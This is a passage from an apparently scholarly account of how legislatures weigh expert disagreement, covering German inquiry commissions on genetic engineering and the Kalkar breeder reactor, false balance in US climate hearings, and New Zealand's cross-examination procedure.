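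According to Gill, the commission mainly considered near-term effects that were easy to specify, preferred technically testable claims, and put the burden of proof on critics. He argues that this approach is logically flawed because nobody can observe the future, so all evidence about it consists of past cases and an argument that the new case resembles them. If members accept only close resemblances, a witness cannot give them evidence of a danger that is really new. Supporters of genetic engineering could then say that it was no great break with the past, yet object when critics compared it with past technological disasters.

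Critics who did bring past cases often failed as well. Van den Daele reports that members regularly deleted concrete examples from the drafts, such as misconduct by doctors and genetic counsellors, abuses by employers, and environmental scandals, arguing that they were unrepresentative and that everyone agreed such things were intolerable anyway. Yet the commission also rejected a general argument because it lacked cases. Either objection can be reasonable by itself, but together they leave a witness with very little that could count as evidence.

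The critics disagreed about how to respond. At Heidelberg, Altner argued that critics needed specific scientific findings because officials could easily dismiss citizens' general fears as emotional. Hickel was dismayed that the symposium's speakers based their judgment of the technology on risk research. She wanted a clear "no" because people did not want to treat nature in this way, whether or not scientists had found a danger. Altner's approach was more likely to influence a parliament, but it left the burden of proof on critics. Hickel's approach avoided that burden but could not persuade anyone who did not already share her values.

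Reversing the burden of proof completely would also have been unreasonable. Nobody could have shown in 1984 that all the consequences of genetic engineering were foreseeable, so a strict version of Hickel's rule would have stopped useful laboratory work along with dangerous releases. The burden should instead depend on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. A contained experiment can go ahead on fairly weak evidence of safety, because researchers can stop it. Developers of a micro-organism that could spread in the soil should have to provide much stronger evidence, because it may be impossible to recall. The ecologists' answers suggested a similar approach. Lawmakers face the same issue when witnesses warn of losing control over advanced AI, since demanding past cases would settle the question before the witnesses had made their argument.

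### False balance in the United States Congress

A parliament can also give dissenting experts too much weight. A committee that invites one witness from each side of a factual question can create false balance, the impression that specialists are evenly divided when they are not. This can happen even if every witness speaks honestly.

American hearings on climate change are a good place to look for it, because the transcripts are public and researchers can count the witnesses. McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, searched congressional records for hearings on the greenhouse effect between 1990 and 1997. They left out budget hearings and those that touched on the subject only in passing. This gave them 37 hearings with 287 testimonies, which they sorted by the witnesses' affiliations:

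- 104 testimonies (36 percent) from administrators of government agencies and research programmes;
- 80 (28 percent) from natural scientists outside the other groups;
- 60 (21 percent) from industry and its allies, including conservative think tanks and leading climate sceptics;
- 24 (8 percent) from environmental organisations.

The remaining 19 fell outside these groups. McCright and Dunlap also tracked five prominent sceptics: Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer. All except Balling held a position at a conservative think tank. The five testified 13 times in the eight years, while the other natural scientists testified 80 times.

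Over the whole period, the five gave about one in seven of the testimonies in these two groups, but the balance changed over time. Conventional scientists greatly outnumbered the sceptics until 1994, when the sceptics gave a quarter of the scientific testimonies. In each year from 1995 to 1997, the two groups were roughly equal. The Republicans had won both chambers in the November 1994 elections, which gave them control of the committee chairs and the witness lists.

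Most of the change came from a fall in the number of other scientists testifying. The five sceptics testified seven times in the first five years and six times in the last three, only a small increase in the yearly rate. Conventional natural scientists gave 34 of 71 testimonies in 1992, the year of the Rio climate summit, but only one of 26 in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference, when industry and its allies gave 14. Anyone at the 1997 hearings would have heard one of the five sceptics and one conventional scientist, and might have concluded that scientists were evenly split.

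So few witnesses testified each year that a single invitation could change the ratio considerably. McCright and Dunlap chose the five sceptics for their prominence, so less prominent sceptics may have been counted as conventional scientists. However, some of the people who explained mainstream climate research were probably among the administrators, who gave about 65 percent of the testimonies in 1995. The rough equality between the two groups of scientists therefore does not mean that the hearings as a whole were equally divided. The study also cannot show what legislators believed afterwards.

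The transcripts show how some legislators thought about evidence. In 1995, a House subcommittee held hearings on whether political pressure had distorted environmental science. One hearing covered the ozone layer, seven years after the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none. John Doolittle, a Republican, said that scientists had reached no consensus on the problem. Lynn Rivers, a Democrat, asked which peer-reviewed work he had consulted, and he referred her to Singer, who was about to testify. When she objected that Singer did not publish in peer-reviewed journals, Doolittle refused to discuss "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents". George Brown, a Democrat on the parent committee, later wrote that members and witnesses seemed to find sceptics more credible because they contradicted the peer-reviewed consensus.

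Conservatives made the opposite complaint about other hearings. In January 2003, Senator John McCain's Commerce Committee prepared a hearing on a bill to limit greenhouse gases. The National Center for Public Policy Research, one of the think tanks that McCright and Dunlap had studied, called the witness list "tremendously biased" in the bill's favour. In a press release carried by ScienceBlog, it objected that the bill's sponsors had avoided the environment committee, which would normally have had jurisdiction. By choosing witnesses, each committee's chair could present a different picture of the same science. When the environment committee held its own hearing on climate science that summer, two of the three scientists were long-standing sceptics, and both sides claimed victory.

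A better list of witnesses would not have solved every problem. Meyer (2006), in *Intractable Debate*, compared three climate hearings held between 1991 and 2005, which he admits choosing somewhat haphazardly. In October 1991, three scientists with quite different views appeared before a House subcommittee. Jerry Mahlman, a climate modeller, gave a probability for each of his predictions. Lindzen expected better models to show that warming was a small problem. Ralph Cicerone stressed the danger of knowing so little about such a complex system. But all three agreed that legislators could not use current models to decide what to do, that useful information would come within about ten years, and that research needed more money. The legislators generally accepted this. Only Brown objected, in a written statement, that "scientific uncertainty" had become another name for inaction.

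Four years later, Mahlman gave almost the same testimony, adding probabilities for future progress in research. At the same hearing, Michaels argued that the models were wrong, but also that recent changes in their forecasts had confirmed his own lower estimate. A layperson had no good way to tell whether his estimate was better or the models had improved. Meyer thinks this is typical. Members cannot easily separate what most specialists accept from a witness's personal judgement, or that judgement from the witness's political values. He recommends that a neutral body with knowledge of the subject assemble the evidence, and cites as a good example Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had closed in 1995.

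Equal representation is reasonable when people disagree about values, such as how much economic growth to give up for a stable climate. On a factual question, members need to know how many specialists hold each view, and they cannot learn this from one witness on each side. A committee could still invite a sceptic, as long as someone says at the start how many specialists share the sceptic's view and what evidence specialists disagree about.

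### Cross-examination in New Zealand

New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification used a procedure closer to a court's. The minister in charge invited Thomas Eichelbaum, a former chief justice, to chair it, and the other members were a scientist, a physician and a bishop. Three lawyers served as "counsel assisting". Their duties included bringing all the relevant evidence before the commission and keeping the hearings fair, according to the commission's *Context and process* (2001).

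The commission first asked the public what it should examine. In August 2000, up to 200 people attended each of three meetings in Wellington, where they wrote issues on cards and sorted them into groups. Several hundred more contributions came in over the internet. The commissioners had also ordered and published background papers on nine subjects, including ethics, economics and Māori concerns. The German commission's members, by contrast, drew up their questions themselves.

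An organisation could then apply to become an "Interested Person", which allowed it to present evidence at the formal hearings. Each party brought its own expert witnesses, so the commissioners did not have to decide which scientists represented a field. Peter Wills, a theoretical biologist at the University of Auckland, testified in November 2000 for six organisations critical of genetic modification. *Peter Wills' Testimony To GM Commission* (Wills, 2000) lists all six, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Green Party. No majority could refuse to hear him because of his politics. Supporters of genetic modification could bring witnesses too, and some had more resources. AgResearch, a state-owned research institute, supplied statements from at least four witnesses.

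The parties could also question one another's witnesses, within limits the commission set. The clearest evidence is *Next week at the Royal Commission* (2001), which announced that the commission had extended its hearings so that interested parties could cross-examine the Environmental Risk Management Authority (ERMA), the regulator that decided on field trials. Organisations that opposed field trials could question the officials who had approved them, in public and on the record. In the German commission, by contrast, the Greens' own specialist could not sit in the room.

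Cross-examination would have suited some of the exchanges in Bonn and Washington. A lawyer or rival scientist could have asked Winnacker how he proposed to limit the loss of diversity, or asked Michaels why he trusted the newer models only when they agreed with him. The commission also allowed parties to submit rebuttal evidence and closing statements, so they could respond after a witness had answered. It put submissions, witness statements and transcripts on its website, so readers could check how a claim had held up under questioning without relying on the commission's summary.

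The commission's formal hearings took twelve weeks and a few additional days between October 2000 and March 2001. It heard from about 400 witnesses and others and produced close to 5,000 pages of transcripts, according to Scoop's *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*. The budget, which the government raised from 4.8 to 6.2 million New Zealand dollars, also covered 15 public meetings, 28 Māori workshops, 11 Māori assemblies, a youth forum and a telephone survey.

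Critics still found the procedure too restrictive. *A Tale Of Two Commissions* (2001), an opponent's article on the news site Scoop, objected that the commission gave no individual the status of a party, which kept out well-informed people who could have cross-examined witnesses. This was partly because the law on commissions of inquiry gave the right to appear only to those with an interest beyond that of the general public. The article also complained that witnesses did not testify under oath and so did not risk prosecution for perjury. An oath may deter lies, but it would have done little to resolve honest disagreements about what engineered organisms would do. Another objection was that one official on the staff had come from, and later returned to, ERMA, which had approved all 23 field trials it had decided on. A later version of the article added that the media hardly reported the hearings,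 so few people noticed what cross-examination revealed.

Open questioning did not reconcile opponents to the outcome either. The commission's recommendations included resuming field trials, despite strong public opposition, as Rogers-Hayden and Hindmarsh point out in *Modernity Contextualises New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*. Much of that opposition rested on values, including a wish to keep the country free of genetic engineering, and a cross-examiner can expose a weak prediction more easily than a value that others do not share.

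## Commissioning two rival risk studies: the Kalkar reactor, 1980–1982

In 1981 the West German government hired a reactor safety company to analyse the risk of the SNR 300 breeder reactor at Kalkar, and it also funded a group of critics to make their own calculations. This was a more demanding test than cross-examination, which can show that a forecast is weak but cannot supply a better one.

In 1978 the Bundestag reserved the start-up decision for itself because some members feared that running the reactor would commit the country to breeders permanently. In 1980 the first nuclear commission could not agree on whether to start it. Its members agreed that the decision could wait, since the reactor was years from completion. They also agreed that it had to be about as safe as a modern pressurised water reactor, the most common kind of light-water reactor. They recommended further studies,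 involving scientists with different views of the breeder, so that the next commission could give an answer with wide support.

That second commission began work in June 1981. Its report on Kalkar, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), is the main record of what followed. It lists seven legislators and nine experts, one more expert than the table of inquiries above shows.

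### Why the breeder needed its own analysis

In a pressurised water reactor, the water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. If the water leaks out, the chain reaction stops, but the fuel goes on producing heat and can melt. The SNR 300 used fast neutrons and liquid sodium coolant. If the sodium boiled or the fuel slumped together, the chain reaction would speed up, and the surge of power could destroy the core unless control rods stopped the reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a Bethe-Tait accident, after the two physicists who worked out the theory in the 1950s.

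The sodium also had advantages. It stayed more than 300 degrees below its boiling point in normal operation, so a leak would not make it boil away, and it could carry off leftover heat without pumps. The reactor had two separate shutdown systems, one dropping rods into the core from above and the other pulling them in from below. Its tank could withstand a mechanical energy release of 370 megajoules, roughly the energy of 90 kilograms of TNT. So it was not obvious which type of reactor was safer.

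The Karlsruhe nuclear research centre first reviewed the scientific literature for any sign that an accident could release more than 370 megajoules. The commission discussed the review with four outside specialists, two chosen by each side, and Hans Bethe sent a short comment. The majority concluded that members could practically rule out a larger release. The second study had to estimate how likely the various accidents were and how much harm they would do.

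### Who did the calculations, and on what terms

In March 1981 the research minister asked Adolf Birkhofer of the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a company that assesses nuclear safety, to lead this second study. To bring in the critics, the former commission chairman Reinhard Ueberhorst proposed Jochen Benecke, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute in Munich. Benecke and his colleagues founded the Forschungsgruppe Schneller Brüter (FGSB, the "fast breeder research group") to do this work. They were formally subcontractors of GRS, whose work they were checking, but they worked on selected questions under their own scientific direction. Birkhofer was to combine all the contributions into one report.

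Birkhofer was also an expert member of the commission and sat on the subcommittee that evaluated the studies, so he in effect helped judge his own company's work. This does not show that his figures were wrong. No member of the FGSB sat on the commission, although the critics had sympathetic members there, including Günter Altner of the Öko-Institut.

The two teams also had unequal access to data. According to GRS's published summary, *Risikoorientierte Analyse zum SNR-300* (1984), the Karlsruhe centre took part in the analysis, and GRS reused many investigations from the licensing procedure, rechecking them only where its own task involved different conditions. The critics depended on others for such material, as outside testers of AI models do today. In December 1981, five months after the critics received their contract, the Bundestag asked the government to ensure that the documents for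 the studies were available at once. The minority later wrote that the FGSB was not solely to blame for its delays.

The majority saw those delays differently. The ministry had extended the original deadline from the end of 1981 to 30 April 1982, and Benecke repeatedly confirmed that he would meet the new date. But on 4 March some of his colleagues presented a new work programme and asked for time until the end of September. The commission could not agree on an answer, so the matter went to the full Bundestag, which sided with the Social Democrats and Free Democrats and granted most of the extra time.

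GRS delivered its study on 30 April. At the start of September, the commission's chairman, the Social Democrat Harald Schäfer, brought both teams together for two days to find out where their results differed and why. The FGSB delivered its first volume on 6 September and its second on 13 September, ten days before the commission's deadline. The teams never wrote the joint report the ministry had ordered. GRS said the critics' work had arrived too late to include. Commission members had more than four months to study the GRS analysis but less than two weeks to study the complete FGSB analysis.

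### What GRS calculated

Nobody had operated the SNR 300, so GRS could not count past accidents. It listed the events that could start one, worked out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiplied the probabilities. The most important sequence ran as follows:

1. About 12 times a year, a disturbance makes it necessary to shut the reactor down.
2. Both shutdown systems fail mechanically in one of every 10 million such cases.
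3. This destroys the core about 1.2 times in a million years.
4. In about 0.3 percent of these accidents, the energy released exceeds what the tank can withstand.
5. A very large release of this kind therefore happens about four times in a billion years.

Adding the other causes, including earthquakes, raised the figure for the worst category of release to about one in 100 million per year. GRS estimated the probability of any accident that destroys the core at about two in a million per year. For Biblis B, a large pressurised water reactor, it had earlier estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 10,000 per year, some fifty times higher.

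In the worst category, GRS expected up to about 14,000 later cancer deaths, most of them far from the reactor, because very many people would each receive a small dose. It expected no early deaths from radiation sickness. Up to 90,000 people might have to move. The number of cancer deaths would roughly triple if the reactor used plutonium from light-water reactors instead of the kind GRS had assumed.

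Two steps in this calculation depended heavily on judgement. Computer simulations could not settle the question in step 4, so the 0.3 percent used there came from a questionnaire answered by 18 specialists in Germany and abroad. GRS acknowledged this and described all its probabilities as subjective.

The failure rate in step 2 is even harder to confirm. At 12 shutdowns a year, engineers would have to watch the reactor for more than 800,000 years to see 10 million. GRS defended such small numbers by pointing to aircraft, whose vital systems must be similarly reliable. But many identical aircraft together fly millions of hours, and there was only one SNR 300.

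Two shutdown systems can make failure very rare if they fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 3,000 attempts, an invented figure. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in 9 million attempts. But if one in a hundred failures of the first system has a cause that also disables the second, such as a shared design error, they fail together about once in 300,000 attempts, thirty times as often. GRS acknowledged that common causes mattered more for a prototype than for a familiar reactor. In its results, earthquakes, which could disable both systems at once, made up about half of the figure for the worst releases.

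GRS also estimated how far off its figures might be. Excluding earthquakes, its best estimate for the worst category was six in a billion per year, but the plausible range reached up to five in ten million, about eighty times as high. GRS still concluded that severe accidents appeared rarer and less harmful at Kalkar than at Biblis B.

### What the critics calculated

The FGSB's estimates were orders of magnitude higher for the likelihood that the core would be destroyed, the likelihood that the energy release would exceed the tank's limit, and the severity of the consequences. Seven members of the majority summarised its worst case as 2.7 million deaths and permanent contamination of an area twice the size of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where Kalkar lies.

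These figures and the right-hand column of the table come from the critics' opponents on the commission, who had only days to examine the final report. This evidence still shows where the two analyses differed.

| Step | GRS | FGSB, according to its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Two independent systems make failure extremely rare | No credit for having two independent systems |
| Energy release after core destruction | Rarely above 370 megajoules | Above 370 megajoules every time |
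| Outer containment in the worst case | Holds for about five minutes | Fails at once |
| Material that escapes | About 5 percent of the core's plutonium | More than a third of the core's ceramic fuel, including 500 kg of plutonium oxide |
| Plutonium absorbed through the gut | Internationally accepted value | Ten times that value |
| Harm from alpha radiation | Internationally accepted value | Five times that value |
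| Deaths | Up to about 14,000, all from later cancers | 2.7 million |

Despite the difference in the last row, the two teams agreed that the main route to a Bethe-Tait accident was for the coolant pumps to stop and neither shutdown system to work. The FGSB also used GRS's model to calculate the consequences of a release. The estimated death tolls differed by a factor of about 190, and since the model was the same, most of that gap must have come from the teams' inputs. GRS and the Karlsruhe centre reported that with accepted values, the FGSB's calculation gave results of the same order as their own.

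According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the majority called the FGSB's figures scientifically untenable. Some of its objections were easy to check, such as that the FGSB had confused the diameter of particles with their radius. Others concerned judgement, such as how much weight to give specialists most of their colleagues disagreed with. The most damaging objection was that the FGSB had given no probabilities for its damage figures. Without them, nobody could calculate a risk from its study and compare it with that of Biblis B, as the commission had to do.

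The critics had some reason to concentrate on GRS's weak points, since their contract covered only selected questions. But this left the commission with one complete risk analysis and one partial study that largely criticised it, so a member who distrusted GRS's numbers could not simply use the FGSB's instead.

### How the commission split

Eleven of the sixteen members recommended that the Bundestag lift its reservation. They relied on GRS's study, but claimed less than its figures suggested because the results for a prototype were so uncertain. They concluded only that the SNR 300 and Biblis B had about equal accident risks, and that the SNR 300 was at least as safe. They also wanted the operators to start the reactor in stages and train the staff specially for a breeder.

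The minority consisted of two Social Democratic legislators, Schäfer and Klaus Kübler, and three professors: Altner, the physicist Dieter von Ehrenstein and the philosopher Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich. They recommended that the Bundestag refuse to let the reactor start. They considered its accident probability essentially unknown and its maximum damage considerably greater than that of a light-water reactor. They did not adopt the FGSB's accident probabilities either, because they found neither study's figures well enough established. They argued that a lack of operating experience made the probability of an accident at a prototype hard to estimate, but affected damage estimates much less.

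They also objected that GRS had analysed an improved reactor, not the one then going through licensing. GRS's summary supports this on at least one important point. In the worst accident, the pressure in the outer containment would reach twice its design value within seconds. GRS assumed that the containment would fail only at about four times the design value, so it would hold for some five minutes and much of the radioactive material would settle inside. According to the summary, engineers could build it to this standard without difficulty and would do so later. That was a reasonable plan, but the Bundestag was voting on a reactor that did not yet have these improvements.

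Another objection was that the studies left out sabotage, war and unplanned actions by the staff. The majority replied that an attack could not cause accidents fundamentally different from those the studies already covered, and that no operating nuclear plant had been seriously attacked. GRS said similarly that human error could change how often accidents happened but could not create new kinds.

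This reply covers only how bad an accident could be. The minority worried mainly that such causes made accidents more likely, and GRS's figure for the shutdown systems does little to resolve that concern because it is based on equipment failing by chance, and a saboteur could disable both systems on purpose. The majority had a fair point that nobody can put a reliable probability on such an act. Light-water reactors have the same problem, so leaving sabotage out distorts the comparison only if the breeder is easier to attack or an attack on it would do more damage.

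The Social Democrat Peter Reuschenbach and the trade unionist Alois Pfeiffer voted with the majority but came close to the minority on this point. They wrote that the reactors differed clearly only if someone broke through the technical barriers, because the breeder's core could then do more harm. They still judged the overall risk to be in the same range because better containment and more careful operation might compensate, though they admitted that these effects were hard to measure.

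The two sides also disagreed about what question they had to answer. The minority wanted proof that the reactor's benefits justified its risk, and argued that the country no longer needed it and that its costs had risen enormously. The majority replied that the mandate covered only safety and excluded costs. In April 1982 the Bundestag had asked for a recommendation "from the standpoint of safety". But in 1978 it had promised to hold a fundamental political debate before any start-up, and it would be difficult to hold that debate without discussing the reactor's purpose.

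### Expected harm and worst-case harm

Part of the dispute was how to compare a rare disaster with a more frequent but smaller accident. One method is to multiply the probability of an accident by its damage, which gives the expected harm, or the average over a very long time. The other is to look at the worst accident that could happen. The two methods can rank the same options differently, as these invented power plants show.

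| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Deaths in an accident | 100 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Plant B's expected harm is a tenth of Plant A's, but its worst case is a thousand times worse. Someone who trusts both probabilities and considers every death equally bad should choose B. A government might still choose A, because a country can cope with a hundred deaths much more easily than with a hundred thousand.

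The choice becomes harder if the probabilities are uncertain. If an accident at Plant B is eighty times more likely than the engineers believe, Plant B causes 0.08 expected deaths a year, eight times as many as Plant A. GRS's estimates were about this uncertain for its worst category of accident, where the top of the range was about eighty times the best estimate. Plant B's advantage depended entirely on a probability that nobody could check. The minority mainly argued that if members did not know how likely an accident was, they could not calculate the expected harm, so the size of the worst accident deserved more weight.

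GRS's own results show that the two measures can lead to different priorities. More than 98 percent of the expected harm at Kalkar came from a possible failure of the cooling for spent fuel stored in sodium, which GRS estimated would happen about once in 25,000 years. This accident would do less damage than the worst core accident but was thousands of times more likely. GRS's estimate was probably too high, because it made very pessimistic assumptions about this case. Even so, someone trying to reduce expected harm would have started with the storage pool, and someone worried about the worst case would have started with the core.

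Judging a technology by its worst-case harm also has a serious weakness, because one can nearly always imagine something worse. The majority argued that no technology has an absolute upper limit of damage, so one must always consider damage together with its probability. GRS did not calculate the consequences of accidents that it expected to happen less than once in a billion years. Both sides admitted that any such cut-off is subjective. The minority concluded that politicians, not risk analysts, should set it.

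Both sides used more than one measure of risk. The first commission had unanimously required that an energy system be acceptable in both its expected harm and its maximum damage. In 1982 the majority agreed that multiplying probability by damage was, on its own, a poor way to compare technologies when rare accidents could do great damage. The choice of measure cannot explain the whole split, because GRS's figures favoured the breeder on both expected harm and maximum damage. The minority also disputed the figures, and rejected in particular the finding that the worst accident at Kalkar would be less harmful than the worst at Biblis B.

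### The decision, and whether the studies changed anyone's mind

The commission signed its report on 24 September 1982, just as the coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats was breaking up. A week later Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor, and in December the new majority in the Bundestag lifted the reservation. *Der "Schnelle Brüter" in Kalkar* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1983) contains the commission's report, the plenary debates and the decision.

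*The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs of its History* (Marth, 1994) records that the reactor was finished but never went into operation. The Bundestag had given its approval, but North Rhine-Westphalia, which was responsible for licensing, withheld the permit that the operators still needed, and the project ended in 1991. *Die Geschichte von Bau und Betrieb des deutschen Schnellbrüter-Kernkraftwerks KNK*, a history of a smaller breeder at Karlsruhe, attributes this to political reasons. The outcome does not show which team was right, and even thirty years of safe operation would hardly have tested an estimate of two core accidents in a million years.

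There is little sign that the studies changed anyone's mind. Some members of the first commission had expected to approve the reactor's start-up, and others had not yet been convinced. Two years later, the second commission was still divided. Altner, von Ehrenstein, Meyer-Abich and Schäfer, who had all served on the first commission, voted against start-up. Reuschenbach and Pfeiffer, who had also served on it, voted in favour, but they wrote that their position followed from a general belief in technical progress and involved some subjective judgement.

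The minority's reasons suggest that even a much better study might not have changed its vote. It justified its recommendation with six findings, only one of which concerned the comparison of safety. The other five dealt with questions the two risk studies could not have answered, namely whether the country needed the reactor for its energy supply, technology or industry, and whether it was worth the money.

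Members also disagreed about whether hiring critics had been worthwhile. The seven who had attacked the FGSB's death toll declared that the attempt to use "so-called critical scientists" for decisions had failed. Reuschenbach and Pfeiffer considered both studies a valuable record of what specialists knew. They thought that, given the uncertainties, the studies pointed to about the same risk of internal technical accidents for the breeder and a light-water reactor. This reading is surprising, since the two analyses differed by orders of magnitude. The other members of the majority had taken the same FGSB report to mean that the breeder was more dangerous.

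## How expert disagreement is recorded or settled

The first nuclear commission considered whether Germany needed nuclear power at all. It described the competing energy policies side by side and let each member judge them. Two years later, the second commission, which had many of the same members, split eleven to five over the narrower question of the Kalkar reactor. Unlike the first nuclear commission, the genetic engineering commission looked for recommendations that nearly everyone could sign. Its report included a minority opinion from the Greens, who refused to sign them.

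### The rule for joint work

Ueberhorst told the first nuclear commission at its opening sitting that members could keep the positions they had taken in the public debate. In return, supporters of nuclear power had to help plan an energy supply without it, and opponents had to name criteria under which they would accept it.

This rule gives each side work that may weaken its own case. A supporter who helps to calculate an energy supply without reactors may find that it is feasible, and an opponent who names a safety standard may later see a reactor meet it. The rule also makes objections more useful. An engineer can't test a design against the statement that nuclear power is unacceptable, but could test it against the demand that no accident may make a town permanently uninhabitable (an invented example).

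According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the members agreed on four criteria for judging any energy system:

- economic efficiency, which included reliable supply, jobs and the burden on public budgets;
- international compatibility, which included dependence on imports and the spread of weapons technology;
- environmental compatibility, which included health, the climate and the risk of accidents;
- social compatibility, which included basic rights and the freedom of later generations to live differently.

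The commission also explained that the four criteria could rarely settle the choice between energy systems by themselves. One system is clearly better than another only if it is better on all four. Usually each has some advantages, so somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. The commission regarded this weighting as a political judgement that no quantitative model could replace.

Ueberhorst's rule was harder to apply because the list also required a socially compatible energy system to be capable of winning a broader political consensus. Engineers cannot design that into a reactor, and opponents could make nuclear power fail the test by continuing to oppose it.

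### Four energy paths

The commission then described four possible energy policies, which it called paths, for the 50 years to 2030. Together they covered the range of opinion among its members.

| Path | Approach | Economic growth per year, before and after 2000 | Energy saving | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Increase supply | 3.3%, then 1.4% | Follows the existing trend | Large expansion, with breeders and reprocessing after 2000 |
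| 2 | Mainly increase supply, but also limit demand | 2.0%, then 1.1% | Strong | Expansion, but less than in Path 1 |
| 3 | Mainly limit demand | 2.0%, then 1.1% | Very strong | Gradual exit, none after 2000 |
| 4 | Cut demand and meet it largely from renewable sources and German coal | 2.0%, then 1.1% | As much as possible | Germany gives it up |

At these growth rates, the economy would roughly triple by 2030 in Path 1 and double in the other three. Nobody on the commission asked for an immediate end to growth or expected a return to Germany's growth rates from before the oil crisis.

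The members used the same figures in all four paths for factors that mattered less or about which they saw little uncertainty. Every path assumed a population of about 50 million in 2030 and more comfort, including 30 million private cars instead of 23 million and about 40 square metres of living space per person instead of 28. Supporters of nuclear power therefore could not dismiss Path 4 as a plan for making people live more modestly.

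Where members disagreed because they held different values, the commission gave the paths different assumptions. It treated some disagreements among outside specialists the same way. In October 1979 it asked ten of them how the structure of the German economy would change. This mattered because making steel, aluminium and basic chemicals takes far more energy than most other production. The specialists disagreed even about the direction of the change. The commission used several assumptions instead of choosing the most convincing specialist or taking an average. For Paths 1 and 2, it assumed that the output of basic materials would grow half as fast as the rest of industry, and for Paths 3 and 4, that it would stop growing. A variant of Path 1 had no structural change.

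The commission also reversed the usual calculation for Path 2. Forecasters normally assume a rate of economic growth and work out how much energy it requires. The commission fixed the other factors first, estimated how much energy Germany could obtain, and calculated how much growth this would allow. It then used the same growth rate for Paths 3 and 4, so that differences between these three paths came from energy policy and the structure of industry.

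The calculations came from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, which was also working on the fast breeder. In *Modellrechnungen mit SOPKA-E für die Energiepfade der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“*, Faude (1983) explains that the centre's staff adapted a program they had used for nuclear fuel cycles. Critics of nuclear power therefore had to rely on a model from an institution with an interest in the outcome. This was less of a problem than it would be for a forecast, because the commission's members chose the main assumptions and the program calculated what followed from them. Faude emphasised that the numbers described the character of possible futures and were not meant as precise predictions of, for example, petrol consumption in 2030.

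There were good reasons to distrust a single forecast. In 1973 the West German government expected the country to use energy equivalent to 610 million tonnes of coal in 1985, and wanted at least 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by then. A year later, after the oil crisis, it cut the energy forecast to 555 million tonnes but raised the nuclear figure to 45,000 megawatts. At the end of 1985 the country had 17,246 megawatts, as Ziesing, Meyer-Abich and colleagues (1986) report in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. By then most forecasters expected energy demand to rise little or not at all before 2000, an assumption many people would have considered radical when it was part of Path 3 in 1980. The forecasters still expected nuclear power to expand, however.

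### What the first nuclear commission agreed on

The commission jointly adopted the description of the paths but did not vote on which was best. Its report contains eleven separate assessments, which give the views of all fifteen members and fill nearly 50 pages. The three Christian Democrats signed one together, as did Altner and von Ehrenstein, who opposed nuclear power. The three Social Democrats each wrote their own, so readers can see where members of the same party disagreed.

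Members could also object to a single sentence without rejecting the chapter. For example, the joint text mentioned American studies claiming that renewables could meet up to 20 percent of US energy demand by 2000. The three Christian Democrats and Knizia, from the electricity industry, added a footnote warning that this did not mean Germany could do the same, because its climate and consumption habits were too different.

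A broad majority of the commission, but not every member, supported each of the five parts that contained conclusions or recommendations for policy. The commission printed the dissenting votes with those parts, which covered energy policy in the 1980s, energy saving and renewable sources, reactor safety, nuclear waste, and the breeder reactor.

On the main question, the commission concluded that it was too early to decide for or against nuclear power. Ziesing and colleagues quote its expectation that a decision would be possible in about 1990, when it would be easier to judge whether the conditions for giving up nuclear power, above all the necessary energy savings, were being met. Until then, the government was supposed to promote energy saving and new technology quickly, so that the routes with and without nuclear power could compete fairly.

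The plan postponed the decision but gave an approximate date for it and described the evidence that should matter. Both sides could accept it without conceding anything, since each could expect to be proved right over the next ten years. But the plan depended on governments promoting energy saving and on no event forcing an earlier decision. The Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986, and that summer Ziesing wrote that the debate over leaving nuclear power immediately had pushed such long-term strategies aside.

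The Christian Democrats' minority opinion on the commission's future is a good example of a useful dissent. They agreed that the work was unfinished, but wanted ordinary parliamentary committees to continue it, and they wrote their own list of further studies. The majority wanted a risk study comparing Kalkar with a modern pressurised water reactor, but the Christian Democrats wanted one of Kalkar alone. They added a study of renewable energy and left out an assessment of the social effects of different energy systems, including their vulnerability to war, terrorism and sabotage. Anyone comparing the two lists in 1980 could see that sabotage would cause trouble later, as it did when the second commission judged Kalkar.

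### What citizens made of the paths

Because the paths were specific, other people could use them. The research ministry proposed two studies of their social compatibility, and the nuclear research centre at Jülich carried out one of them. Renn, Albrecht-Lohmar and colleagues (1986) describe it in *Sozialverträglichkeit unterschiedlicher Energiesysteme*. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They interviewed nine organisations, ranging from the federation of German industry to an association of ecological research institutes, about the values by which they judged energy policy.
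2. Specialists estimated how each path would perform by these standards. For social and political effects, 18 experts from different fields answered several rounds of questions and tried to resolve their differences.
3. About 500 citizens in seven towns studied the results for four days, heard speakers from opposing sides and rated the paths. They worked in 24 "planning cells", groups of randomly selected people who get time off from their jobs to study a public question.

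The nine organisations largely agreed on the most general values but disagreed about how much each value mattered and how well the energy systems served it. The commission's members had likewise accepted the same criteria but disagreed about policy.

The citizens and experts rated Paths 2 and 3 best overall. Renn and colleagues add that each would offend some groups' values, so a government would have to compensate those groups politically. Path 2 expanded nuclear power and Path 3 ended it, so the result did not settle the nuclear question. It suggested that people wanted energy saving without the most extreme version of either policy. The study's design may partly explain this, because people who choose from a ranked set of options often avoid both ends. The citizens were also not a representative sample, because not everyone can spare four days. One of the project's leaders, Wolf Häfele,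 had been an expert member of the commission that devised the paths.

### Minimum consensus in the genetic engineering commission

The genetic engineering commission collected the facts before it took up questions of value, and it did not describe competing futures. Members with conflicting wishes submitted additional motions, and Gill reports that the commission at first simply added these to the list. Groups of three or four members then worked on the separate fields.

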